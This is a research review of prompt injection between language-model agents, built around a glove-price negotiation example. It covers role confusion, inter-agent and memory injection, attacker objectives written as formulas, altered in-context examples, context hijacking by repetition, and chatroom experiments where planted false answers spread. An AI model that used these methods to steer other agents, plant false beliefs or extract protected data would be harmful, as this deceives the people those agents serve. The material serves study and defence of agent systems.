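# Prompt injection between language-model agents: how one agent steers what another learns from its context, with and without access to the model

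## Agents, contexts and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that ends up in the material the model reads, and that text makes the model depart from what its user or developer intended. The attack doesn't require a break-in, and it leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Agents are language models that act in steps by using tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment system, or by exchanging messages. The attack is most serious for them because a misled agent can take harmful actions, such as sending money, as well as write something wrong.

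The other party to those messages may also be an agent. For example, two agents might negotiate the price of 1,000 boxes of surgical gloves, one buying for a clinic that will pay at most $9 a box and the other selling for a wholesaler with surplus stock. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), pairs of language models bargain in a similar way, as buyer and seller, over real consumer products. The clinic's agent has to read the other agent's messages to do its job, and the wholesaler gains if those messages also steer the clinic's agent. In that case the wholesaler's agent is the attacker and the clinic's agent is the victim.

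### How a context comes together

A model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next output. For the clinic's agent, this includes the developer's system prompt, which sets out the agent's job and rules. It also includes a request from a manager at the clinic, tool results such as a page of current glove prices, and the wholesaler's messages. If the agent has a memory, the software also looks up notes from earlier deals and pastes them in. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) contains a template for this sort of buyer that puts the role, the product information, the state of the negotiation and the conversation so far in one prompt, along with the buyer's top price and an order never to reveal it.

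The context grows as the agent works. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent receives its prompts, looks up documents if it has a database to search, reasons about the next step and writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its input values. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. A message that the wholesaler sent in round one is therefore still in the context in round ten, unless the software has removed it.

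Developers label each piece by its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, defines five labels, or roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank the user's. Tool results have no authority, so the model may use the information in them but should ignore any instructions unless a higher-ranking party has delegated authority to them. None of the five roles is meant for another party's agent, so a developer has to put the wholesaler's messages under a role that doesn't quite fit. The user role is also used for miscellaneous data, but messages placed there would carry the user's authority unless the developer marks them as quoted or untrusted. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does cover this case. In one of its examples, two agents negotiate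 for different people, and Claude should be courteous to the other agent but doesn't have to follow its instructions.

These are rules about how a model should treat the labels. Before the model runs, though, software joins all the messages into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, with special marker tokens where one role ends and the next begins. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that only these markers distinguish a system instruction from a tool result; no part of the architecture keeps the two apart. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the same problem in developers' templates, which mix trusted text with values that arrive while the program runs. The model has to infer which parts of the combined text have authority.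 An ordinary program, by contrast, can take its commands and its data through separate inputs.

Models are poor at reading role markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped the same web text in different role markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the marker around a given token from a model's internal activations. Because only the markers differed, the probe could learn only their effect. They then took user-style text from real conversations and labelled it as tool output. If the models had relied on the label, the probes should have classified the text as "tool". Instead, in four open-weight models, the probes assigned "user" an average probability of 76 to 88%, while "tool" stayed below 20%.

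This misreading is associated with successful attacks. Ye and colleagues also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file. They kept the command the same and varied only the words around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least user-like and 70% of the time when it scored it as most user-like. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest commercial models represent roles in the same way.

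One defence encodes the role in the tokens' numerical representation and aims to prevent text from imitating that role through wording alone. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that training and labelling can fully solve the problem. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so these methods can only add one on top. It recommends treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can persuade to misuse its powers.

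### Direct, indirect and inter-agent injection

Injections are usually classified by the channel through which the text arrives. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types a message meant to override the system prompt. In indirect injection, the user is innocent, and the attacker plants text in something the agent will fetch, such as a web page or an email. *AgentVisor* (2026) defines the two by which of the agent's inputs the attacker alters. Inter-agent injection reaches the victim through another agent's message or output. That agent's owner may have built it to send such messages, or it may not be designed to attack but has read a poisoned document and passes the contents along. Injection can also work more slowly, through memory. *When Child Inherits* (2026) defines an injection as a payload that enters one agent's memory, where it can also affect any agent that later inherits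 that memory.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) compared the channels on one system, a pipeline of six agents that analyses financial filings. Direct injections succeeded in 19% of attempts, injections through tool outputs in 43% and injections through messages between agents in 31%. Attacks on the agent that coordinates the other five succeeded in 28%. These rates are high because the models date from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and because the paper reports only the highest success rate among the three models for each attack. The ordering is therefore more informative than the rates themselves. Direct injection succeeded least often, and a filter on user input does not check the messages that agents send each other.

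Injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user typically tries to get the model to produce something its safety training forbids. An injection usually makes the model act against its own user's interests. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection against injection, because the resulting action may be ordinary. The clinic's agent is supposed to place orders, and an order at the wrong price looks much like any other. The categories overlap, however, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user poses as the developer to get past the rules.

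### A command, a belief or a policy

Most simply, the wholesaler might want its message to make the victim execute a command, such as confirming an order at $14 a box or disclosing the $9 ceiling. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines the attack as instructions in outside content that are meant to make a model do something its user did not ask for.

A false claim can steer an agent without any instruction. Suppose the wholesaler's agent falsely writes that a factory fire has halved the supply of gloves. If the clinic's agent believes this, it raises its offer, which would be reasonable if there had been a fire. Saying that the agent "believes" the claim means only that its answers and decisions are the same as they would be if the claim were true. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) gives a small example in which planted passages are meant to change the answer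 to whether hertz measure pitch from yes to no. The passages plausibly discuss amplitude and frequency but contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that fraudsters use on people, and that detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

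The third possibility is a change of policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. Here the wholesaler aims less for a good result on any single offer than for a lasting change in the buyer, which might start giving way whenever the seller hesitates or stop asking for rival quotes. Text might cause this change, but so might the wholesaler's own bids, if they reward each concession and answer firmness with a higher price. Choosing actions for their effect on how another player learns is called opponent shaping.

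*Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) falls between the second case and the third. Language models set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, and one firm could edit how market data reached its rival. One edit added a sentence about stagnating demand, although demand in the simulation never changed and the agent already had the parameters. The outcome score was based on the firms' average profit in the last 50 rounds, on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. With Google's Gemma-9B as the pricing model, the score fell from −0.15 to −3.84.

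The sentence clearly did severe damage to the market, but it is unclear whether it helped the attacker, because the score averages over all the firms, and Lee and Park note shifts towards selling below cost. A policy that favours the opponent would be a stronger result than one that ruins both. Deleting the commentary before the agent read it removed the effect. This is an easy fix when the commentary is empty, but when it contains real news, the agent loses that too.

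### The attacker's problem as a formula

For commands, Hofer and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; P_\theta\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},\, x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

Here $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is the part of the context that the attacker does not write: the system prompt, the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. The attacker writes $x_{\text{adv}}$, and the function $C$ combines them, for instance by placing $x_{\text{adv}}$ in the body of an email that the agent retrieves. The model's weights $\theta$ never change, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to an output. The output the attacker wants, such as an agreement to pay $14, is $y^{*}$. The "arg max" selects $x_{\text{adv}}^{*}$, the text that makes the probability of $y^{*}$ as large as possible.

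An attacker who does not know what the victim will be doing can collect $k$ sample tasks, each with its own fixed context and its own target, and look for one text that works across them:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_\theta\big(y^{*(i)} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)},\, x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

Hofer and colleagues call this a universal attack. The same sum fits a false belief if the index $i$ runs over questions instead of tasks. Each $x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)}$ then ends in a different question whose answer depends on the factory fire (how scarce are gloves, should the clinic order early, is $11 a fair price), and $y^{*(i)}$ is the answer consistent with the lie. If a text makes only one of the answers wrong, it has planted a phrase rather than a belief.

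With a policy the target output disappears. Let $a_t$ be the attacker's move in round $t$, $b_t$ the victim's move, $h_{t-1}$ the history of the negotiation up to that point, and $u_A$ the attacker's payoff. The attacker now maximises its expected total over $T$ rounds:

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_A(a_t, b_t)\Big], \qquad b_t \sim P_\theta\big(\,\cdot \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},\, h_{t-1},\, x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

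Many sequences of replies can give the attacker the same profit, so there is no single $y^{*}$ to aim for. Because each reply enters the history and affects the next one, the effect of a small early change may grow or fade. The victim also reads the attacker's moves $a_t$, so a full treatment would optimise them together with the text.

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the victim does what the attacker wanted. For commands, success is easy to check. Hofer and colleagues use a program that inspects the agent's environment afterwards to see whether, say, the email was sent. They also report Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts works. An attack that succeeds on exactly one of four attempts in every test case has an ASR of 25% but a Success@4 of 100%. For beliefs and policies, researchers must first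 choose a threshold for success. Lee and Park count an attack as successful if it moves their profit score by more than 0.5 in either direction, and a different threshold would give a different rate.

### What the attacker can see and what the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access can read the victim's weights and compute gradients of $P_\theta$, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of $y^{*}$. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) needs this access because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, which are samples from $P_\theta$. That is enough for Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one model writes and refines attacks on another. Grey-box access is anything between the two. For example, a service may reveal some values of $P_\theta$, as output probabilities,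 or the losses from fine-tuning. The three names are standard in computer security, and SC Media reported that the US standards institute NIST uses these classes to sort attacks on machine learning by attacker knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of NIST's taxonomy.

An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the model's task. A stranger who has downloaded the open-weight model inside the clinic's agent has full white-box access but may not know that the clinic is buying gloves. A supplier who has dealt with the clinic for years knows the order form, the approval limits and the usual quantities, but can only send the model messages. Hofer and colleagues therefore treat access and task knowledge as separate axes. On the task-knowledge axis, their "single-task" attacker knows the exact request and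 the state of the environment, while the "task-universal" attacker has only a set of representative tasks. Both know the system's layout, including its tools and prompt templates. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows the design.

An attacker who knows the layout of a workflow can steer an agent without any access to the model's weights. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows roughly what a workflow is for and which fields its tools accept. The attacker plants a plausible memo claiming that certain personal details are required. In 120 test calls across five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models, the agents copied protected details into their tool calls in between 20.8% and 75.0% of sessions, depending on the model. The profiles were synthetic and the tool calls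 sent no data out, so these are rates of attempted disclosure.

Wang and colleagues found 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to 20 October 2025. In 23 of them, the attack text came from heuristics, mostly hand-written templates (16 papers). The other 14 used optimisation, an automated search for text that scores well on some objective. Six of those 14 used gradients, and the other eight used gradient-free evolutionary or sampling methods.

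Nine of the 37 papers assume white-box access to the model and 28 assume black-box access. The survey has no grey-box class, and its nine white-box papers include work that uses only the scores behind the model's output probabilities. Thirty of the 37 study attacks on the system's integrity, chiefly by hijacking its goal or its actions. Only two target a system of several agents, and only one states misinformation as the attack's goal. The count is more than a year old and omits all the experiments from 2026, but it explains why there is much more evidence on commands to single agents than on beliefs or on agents that bargain with each other. Wang and colleagues also warn that most evaluations still use hand-written templates, so a defence with an excellent score may never have been tested against an optimised attack.

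## How text in the context changes what a model does

A model can learn a new task from the text it reads without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists four product reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and ends with a fifth review, the model will usually supply the fifth label, although nobody has told it the rule. Anyone who writes some of the examples can therefore influence that label.

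There are two main accounts of how text in the context changes what a model does, and they suggest different attacks. One treats the context as a small training set and reading it as a step of learning, so the attacker looks for the single example that changes the result most. The other treats the context as evidence about what kind of situation the model is in, so the attacker needs enough messages to outweigh the evidence for other situations.

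### Context as a learning step

Most work on the learning-step account uses linear regression, because researchers know the right answer and can compare the model with standard algorithms. The prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden rule $y = wx$, then a query $x_{\text{query}}$ for which the model has to predict $y$. The value of $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise it.

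Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, measures the error and shifts each parameter in the direction that reduces it. Here the only parameter is $w$, and the error over $M$ examples is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

At $w = 0$ the slope of $L$ is $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step of size 1 against the slope gives $w = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction is then

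$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i\, x_{\text{query}}.$$

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can compute this sum with its attention layer. When the layer processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, multiplies information from that token by the weight, and adds up the results. A linear transformer is a simplified version that skips the usual step of making the weights positive and making them sum to one. If the weight for example $i$ is $x_i x_{\text{query}}$ and the information is $y_i$, the layer's output is the sum above.

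In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make a linear attention layer perform one step of gradient descent on examples in its context, and found that training leads to nearly the same weights. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the stronger result in its title for a model with one such layer. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises related work by Ahn and colleagues, who showed that each layer in a stack can perform a further step.

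An attacker can exploit this by changing a single label. With four examples of $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, and a query of 1, the prediction is $(2+2+2+2)/4 = 2$, which is correct. If the attacker replaces one label with −18, the prediction becomes $(2+2+2-18)/4 = -3$. The attacker can choose the −3 in advance and calculate the label needed to produce it. The four labels must total −12, and the three unaltered ones total 6, so the fourth must be −18. With 100 examples, the same attack needs a label of −498, so adding unaltered examples makes the attack more conspicuous but doesn't prevent it. The predictor is vulnerable because it averages all the labels. The median of the four labels would still have been 2.

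### One replaced example

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved that a one-layer linear transformer has this weakness in general. Each input $x_i$ is now a list of numbers, and the trained weights enter the prediction through a matrix $W$:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top} W x_{\text{query}}.$$

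To force a chosen output $y_{\text{bad}}$, the attacker replaces one example with $(x_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})$ and solves for the label:

$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M y_{\text{bad}} - \sum_{\text{others}} y_i\, x_i^{\top} W x_{\text{query}}}{x_{\text{adv}}^{\top} W x_{\text{query}}}.$$

With the numbers from the small example, this is $(-12 - 6)/1 = -18$. The theorem holds for any prompt, any target and every stage of training, except in cases that have probability zero, such as a denominator of exactly zero. The attacker can replace any of the examples, because this simple model has no information about their order.

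Under the theorem, the attacker can also choose between pairing an ordinary input with an extreme label and pairing any non-zero label with a specially chosen input. In the small example, an input of −9 with the ordinary label 2 has the same effect as the label −18. A filter that checks only labels would miss the −9 input.

An attacker using the formula needs white-box access, since $W$ comes from the model's weights, and must also know the other examples and the query. Anwar and colleagues blame the weakness on the algorithm the model learned, a standard statistical method that predicts well on honest data but can't identify and remove outliers. They add that ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, has a similar problem.

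For a more realistic test, Anwar and colleagues trained eight-layer models with the architecture of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained these models from scratch on regression prompts with 40 examples each. No formula gives the attack here, so they searched for it. They picked some examples at random, set the inputs or labels they planned to change to zero, and used gradients through the model to adjust those values until the prediction approached the target. Changing the input of a single example brought the prediction very close. Changing labels alone usually took several examples, whereas one label is always enough against the linear model.

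A longer context made the model more robust when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but made almost no difference when the attacker could alter a fixed proportion of them. For an agent that reads messages from a counterparty, the relevant quantity is therefore the share of the context that the counterparty writes, which may be large in a long negotiation.

An attacker without access to the victim might compute the attack on a surrogate model and hope it also works on the victim. Anwar and colleagues tested this with models that had the same architecture and training recipe but different random seeds, and so different starting weights. Attacks transferred well between models of three or six layers but progressively worse between larger ones, so knowing a larger victim's architecture wasn't enough to control its output. The larger models may have learned different algorithms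 for the same task, or the same algorithm in a different internal form, but the experiment couldn't show which.

Examples altered with the one-step formula pushed the GPT-2-style models' predictions away from the truth but not to the attacker's target. That would be enough for sabotage, but an attacker who wants a particular price from the victim would need to search on the victim itself or on a much closer copy.

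### Training a model against altered examples

Adversarial training means attacking a model during its training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. For each prompt, Anwar and colleagues used five gradient steps to attack the model in its current state, then trained it on the altered prompt. They trained some models this way from the start for 500,000 steps, and others for 100,000 steps after 500,000 steps of ordinary training. The two groups were about equally robust, so a developer could add the protection to an existing model, at least in this setting.

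The protection also extended to stronger attacks than those in the training data. Models trained against three altered examples per prompt were much more robust, particularly to attacks that changed inputs, when seven of the 40 examples were altered, more than a sixth of the context. The result is more surprising because robust regression is hard when the adversary can react to the method, and statisticians have made most of their progress on it only in the last decade or so.

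Training against altered labels gave only modest protection against altered inputs, and vice versa. Label training somewhat reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while input training reduced it very little. Anwar and colleagues advise caution because the task was simple. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) adds a theoretical result for a different simple task, classifying points drawn from bell-shaped clouds.

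### Context as a change in the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent version of the learning-step account that doesn't depend on regression. Each block of a transformer has an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network. The paper shows that a block with some text in its context gives the same output as a block without that text but with slightly different weights.

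Let $z$ be the output of the attention layer without the attacker's message, $z_C$ the output with it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the network that follows. In the simplest version of the result, the equivalent change in the weights is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W (z_C - z)\, z^{\top}}{\lVert z \rVert^{2}}.$$

Multiplying out gives $(W + \Delta W)z = Wz_C$, so everything after this point in the block is the same in both cases. With single numbers, let $W = 3$, $z = 2$ and $z_C = 4$. Then $\Delta W = 3 \times 2 \times 2 / 4 = 3$, and the altered weight gives $6 \times 2 = 12$, the same as $3 \times 4$. The change has rank one, meaning it affects the matrix's response in only one direction.

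This $\Delta W$ is a way to describe the computation, and the model's stored weights don't change. If the software removes the attacker's message from the context, the effect disappears, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep the text in the context or get it into the agent's memory. The formula also has no term for who wrote the message or whether it's an instruction. Any text that alters the attention output alters the effective weights, which fits the earlier finding that only marker tokens separate trusted from untrusted text.

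Two papers soon extended the result to more realistic models. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour extended it to every token position, to blocks after the first, and to blocks with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that practical transformers use. They checked it on a five-layer regression model and left language models to future work. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues had already covered the designs behind Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They removed a prompt from Google's Gemma 3, recomputed the altered weights for every new token, and got nearly the same output probabilities as the original model with the prompt.

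This part of the theory therefore applies to modern language models, but it is of limited use to an attacker. The weight change depends on $z_C$, which the attacker can get only by running the model on the text. Exact equivalence also requires a different change for each token the model processes. Dherin and colleagues approximated these changes with a single fixed one, and in a one-layer regression model the approximation improved as they fitted it to more queries.

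### Where the gradient-descent account is disputed

Dherin and colleagues show that the weight changes from successive tokens can be written as gradient steps, but they concede that any sequence of additive changes can, so this is weak evidence of gradient descent. Their better evidence is a comparison with real fine-tuning, where they trained the weights on the same examples. Both procedures reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions, though that experiment, too, used regression.

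*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raises several objections to the claim that language models learn in context by gradient descent. The regression models are trained directly to learn in context, on the same kind of task used to test them, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text and acquires the ability as a by-product. Showing that some set of weights can implement gradient descent also doesn't show that ordinary training produces those weights.

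The weights in von Oswald's construction also differ from those in real models. In a language model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, released in 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero, far more than in the real matrices. Another problem is that one of the constructed matrices depends on the number of examples in the prompt, and its entries go to infinity when there are none.

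Shen and colleagues also point out that language models are highly sensitive to the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order because it averages over them. Gradient descent that takes one example at a time does depend on order, so the comparison on LLaMA-7B included such variants. In-context learning still behaved differently from gradient descent, and the two changed the model's output probabilities in different ways.

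The failed transfer of the one-step formula is further evidence of this. Even models trained only on regression didn't behave like one step of gradient descent once they had more realistic layers. The claim that models literally learn from context by gradient descent is well supported for one-layer linear models but doubtful for language models. A few examples may still have a large effect, but an attacker has to find them by testing.

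### Context as evidence

The other account uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. On this account, a model that has seen many kinds of text in training uses the context as evidence of which kind it is reading now, and continues the text to match. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) traces the idea to a 2022 result about an ideal predictor trained on artificial sequences, and cautions that the result was not proved for arbitrary prompts in natural language.

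Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into an equation and tested it on language models. They consider a behaviour that a model could adopt, such as answering in the manner of a narcissist, and its alternative, which is to carry on as usual. The odds are the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of the alternative. After $N$ examples of the behaviour,

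$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds before any examples, which is negative for behaviour the model normally avoids. $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence from each example, and $\alpha$ is how quickly additional examples lose their effect. If $\alpha = 0$, every example counts in full. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-\log(\text{odds})})$, converts the log-odds into the probability of the behaviour. Its curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

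Suppose the clinic's agent starts with log-odds of −4 for accepting a supplier's story, and each message supplies one unit of evidence ($\gamma = 1$). The behaviour flips when the log-odds reach zero, which happens when $N^{1-\alpha} = 4$. That takes 4 messages if $\alpha = 0$ and 16 if $\alpha = 0.5$, because $\sqrt{16} = 4$.

| Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour | Messages if α = 0 | Messages if α = 0.5 |
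|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 3 | 9 |
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| +2 | 88.1% | 6 | 36 |

The first messages have little visible effect. With $\alpha = 0$, two messages raise the probability by only 10 percentage points, and the next four raise it by another 76. A defender who tests the agent with only a couple of hostile messages could therefore wrongly conclude that it would also resist six.

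A defender can use training to lower the starting log-odds in the equation. If they fall from −4 to −8, the attacker needs 8 messages instead of 4 when $\alpha = 0$, and 64 instead of 16 when $\alpha = 0.5$. The defender can also cap the number of messages that one party can place in the context, which limits how much those messages can add to the log-odds. The same arithmetic might describe a false claim that several agents repeat, or an opponent's series of moves in a repeated game, if the victim treats each repetition or move as evidence.

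To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues showed models up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each answered to match a chosen personality. They then measured the probability that the model's answer to the next question would match that personality. On Llama-3.1-8B, with five personalities, the equation's predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and its estimates of the flipping point correlated with the actual values at 0.97. They also tested the equation on two other models, of 7 and 9 billion parameters.

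These predictions also covered activation steering, in which someone with access to the model's internals adds a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. In the equation, steering adds a constant to the log-odds. If a defender lowered the log-odds by 1, the attacker would need 25 messages instead of 16 when $\alpha = 0.5$. However, the defender would first have to find a vector for the specific behaviour, and in some models steering had no clear effect.

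The equation fits very well, but only to averages over many prompts, so it can't be used to predict when the model's behaviour will switch in a particular conversation. The experiments also used two competing behaviours and examples that all supported the same one, while a real negotiation contains conflicting evidence from several sources. A careful human buyer would also discount sixteen messages from one supplier with a stake in the sale, but the equation has no separate term for the source.

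### Examples that mislead language models

Two attacks on language models fit these accounts well. Both work through material that looks like harmless background, and neither needs an instruction.

The first alters demonstrations, the worked examples that a developer puts in a prompt to show the model its task. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made small changes to the text of the examples without changing the labels or the user's input. Their program ranks the words by importance, then tries inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or replacing the whole word. It keeps the change that most reduces the probability of the correct answer, provided the sentence's meaning stays close to the original. Any wrong answer counts as a success. They call this a black-box attack, but the program reads the model's output scores, so it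 is a grey-box attack by this report's definitions.

When LLaMA-7B sorted texts by topic, the attack succeeded in 59.39% of cases with one example in the prompt and 97.72% with eight. On a sentiment task, the success rate rose only from 41.90% to 56.42%. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that more examples make in-context learning less robust. However, their attacker could edit every example, so adding examples also gave the attacker more text to change. Their finding is therefore compatible with the regression result, where extra clean examples helped as long as the attacker's share of the context fell.

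They also optimised one set of demonstrations against several inputs in turn, so that it would work on inputs the attacker hasn't seen. These demonstrations succeeded in 72.32% of cases on the topic task. This small universal attack matters more in practice than one built for a single input, because a developer may use the same demonstrations for every user. Correcting the spelling before the model reads the examples should undo many of the character changes, but not the swapped words.

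The other attack, which researchers call context hijacking, uses only true statements. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, asked GPT-2 to complete a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport, and it answered "tennis". They then added a sentence before the prompt saying that Nadal is not good at basketball, and repeated it. GPT-2 small switched to "basketball" after 2 repetitions, GPT-2 medium after 8 and GPT-2 large after 11.

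A person would take the sentence as evidence against basketball, but it seems to have strengthened GPT-2's association between Nadal and basketball within this text. A fact-checker wouldn't catch the attack, since every sentence is correct. Deleting duplicates would stop this version, although an attacker might try several different true sentences instead. The three counts come from one prompt, but Li and colleagues also found that the larger models needed more repetitions on average across four types of task.

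### Depth, size and current models

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the three models' depths of 12, 24 and 36 layers. Their theory again uses linear transformers, but on a task with two possible labels. The model starts from what it has memorised, and each layer uses the context to take one step of gradient descent away from that starting point. The hijacking examples are very close to the query but correctly carry the opposite label. Well-trained deeper models take more and smaller steps, which reduces the damage.

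The size of the effect doesn't match, however. Their upper bound on the error falls as the following term rises:

$$\left(1 - \frac{a}{L}\right)^{L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $a$ grows in proportion to the number of hijacking examples. If the bound's hidden constants don't vary with depth and the term has to stay at 0.5, going from 12 layers to 36 allows only about 2% more hijacking examples. GPT-2 went from 2 repetitions to 11. The larger GPT-2 models are also wider, and the largest has about six times as many parameters as the smallest, so the comparison can't isolate depth.

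Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth. Their attacker was stronger because it optimised the altered examples separately against each model, while Li and colleagues used the same repeated sentence on every model. A deeper model may well resist a fixed text for longer but still fail against one tailored to it, so the result from the tailored attack is the safer guide for a defender.

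In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) give a more optimistic bound for linear transformers, in which the shift in task distribution that a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. This is a different threat from an attacker corrupting one chosen example, because the tasks change as a whole. For larger shifts, the bound has another term that shrinks only with more examples in the context, not with more capacity. They also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters and describe the results as qualitative support.

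The leading models of late 2026 are far larger than any of these, and developers have trained them in whose instructions to follow, so 11 sentences are unlikely to stop one from naming Nadal's sport correctly. The regression attacks also have an advantage over attacks on text, because an attacker can adjust a number smoothly but has to search through separate words and tokens. The weight-change result carries over best, because it follows from the architecture and Goldwaser and colleagues checked it on real language models. The sudden flip is less certain at this scale, but testing for it takes only a model's answer probabilities at different context lengths. Bigelow and colleagues name larger models as a next step.

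## False claims between agents and what memory keeps

An agent can try to plant a false claim in another agent by stating it repeatedly. This requires no access to the victim's weights, no altered examples and no search for clever wording. If a model treats its context as evidence, as in the Bayesian account, enough repetition should change its answers. Most studies of such attacks measure only what the victim then tells the group, which can be a poor guide to what it answers in private.

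### Ten agents and one false answer

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a chatroom to discuss one factual question for 16 rounds. All ten ran on the same model, and each spoke once per round in random order. Zero, one or three of them were attackers, told to argue for the same wrong answer and to push back politely against doubt. The attackers were also told not to invent citations, so they had little besides confidence to persuade the others with. The other agents had ordinary personas, such as a historian or a teacher, and were not warned about the attackers.

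After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate call that the other agents never saw. The prompt for this private probe included the last five rounds of discussion and asked the agent to answer using both its own knowledge and the group's discussion. A judge model labelled each answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and labelled each public message by whether it endorsed the false claim, rejected it, hedged or ignored it. The 143 questions came from three public question sets. Each of the six models discussed every question once with zero, one and three attackers, for a total of 2,574 conversations.

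Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private at the end. One attacker raised the average to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With one attacker, the rate ranged from 19% to 74% depending on the model and the question set. With three attackers, five of the six models reached half of their final rate of false answers within one round, and about 80% of the eventual false answers were in place by round four.

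Someone reading only the chat would have missed most of the false answers that agents held privately. With three attackers, agents privately held the false answer in 51.6% of the turns in which an attacker had already spoken, but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. In one conversation, the attackers argued that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies (the correct answer is Amsterdam). One agent, Grace, privately answered "Orchies" both before and after the second round. In the chat, it only remarked on how many agents had come across Amsterdam and asked what might explain the discrepancy.

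Agents changing their answers after speaking in a round doesn't explain most of the gap, since 87.7% of the answers that were false after a round were already false before it. The judge may have missed some implicit endorsements, so the true gap could be smaller. Agents that kept the right answer openly rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns.

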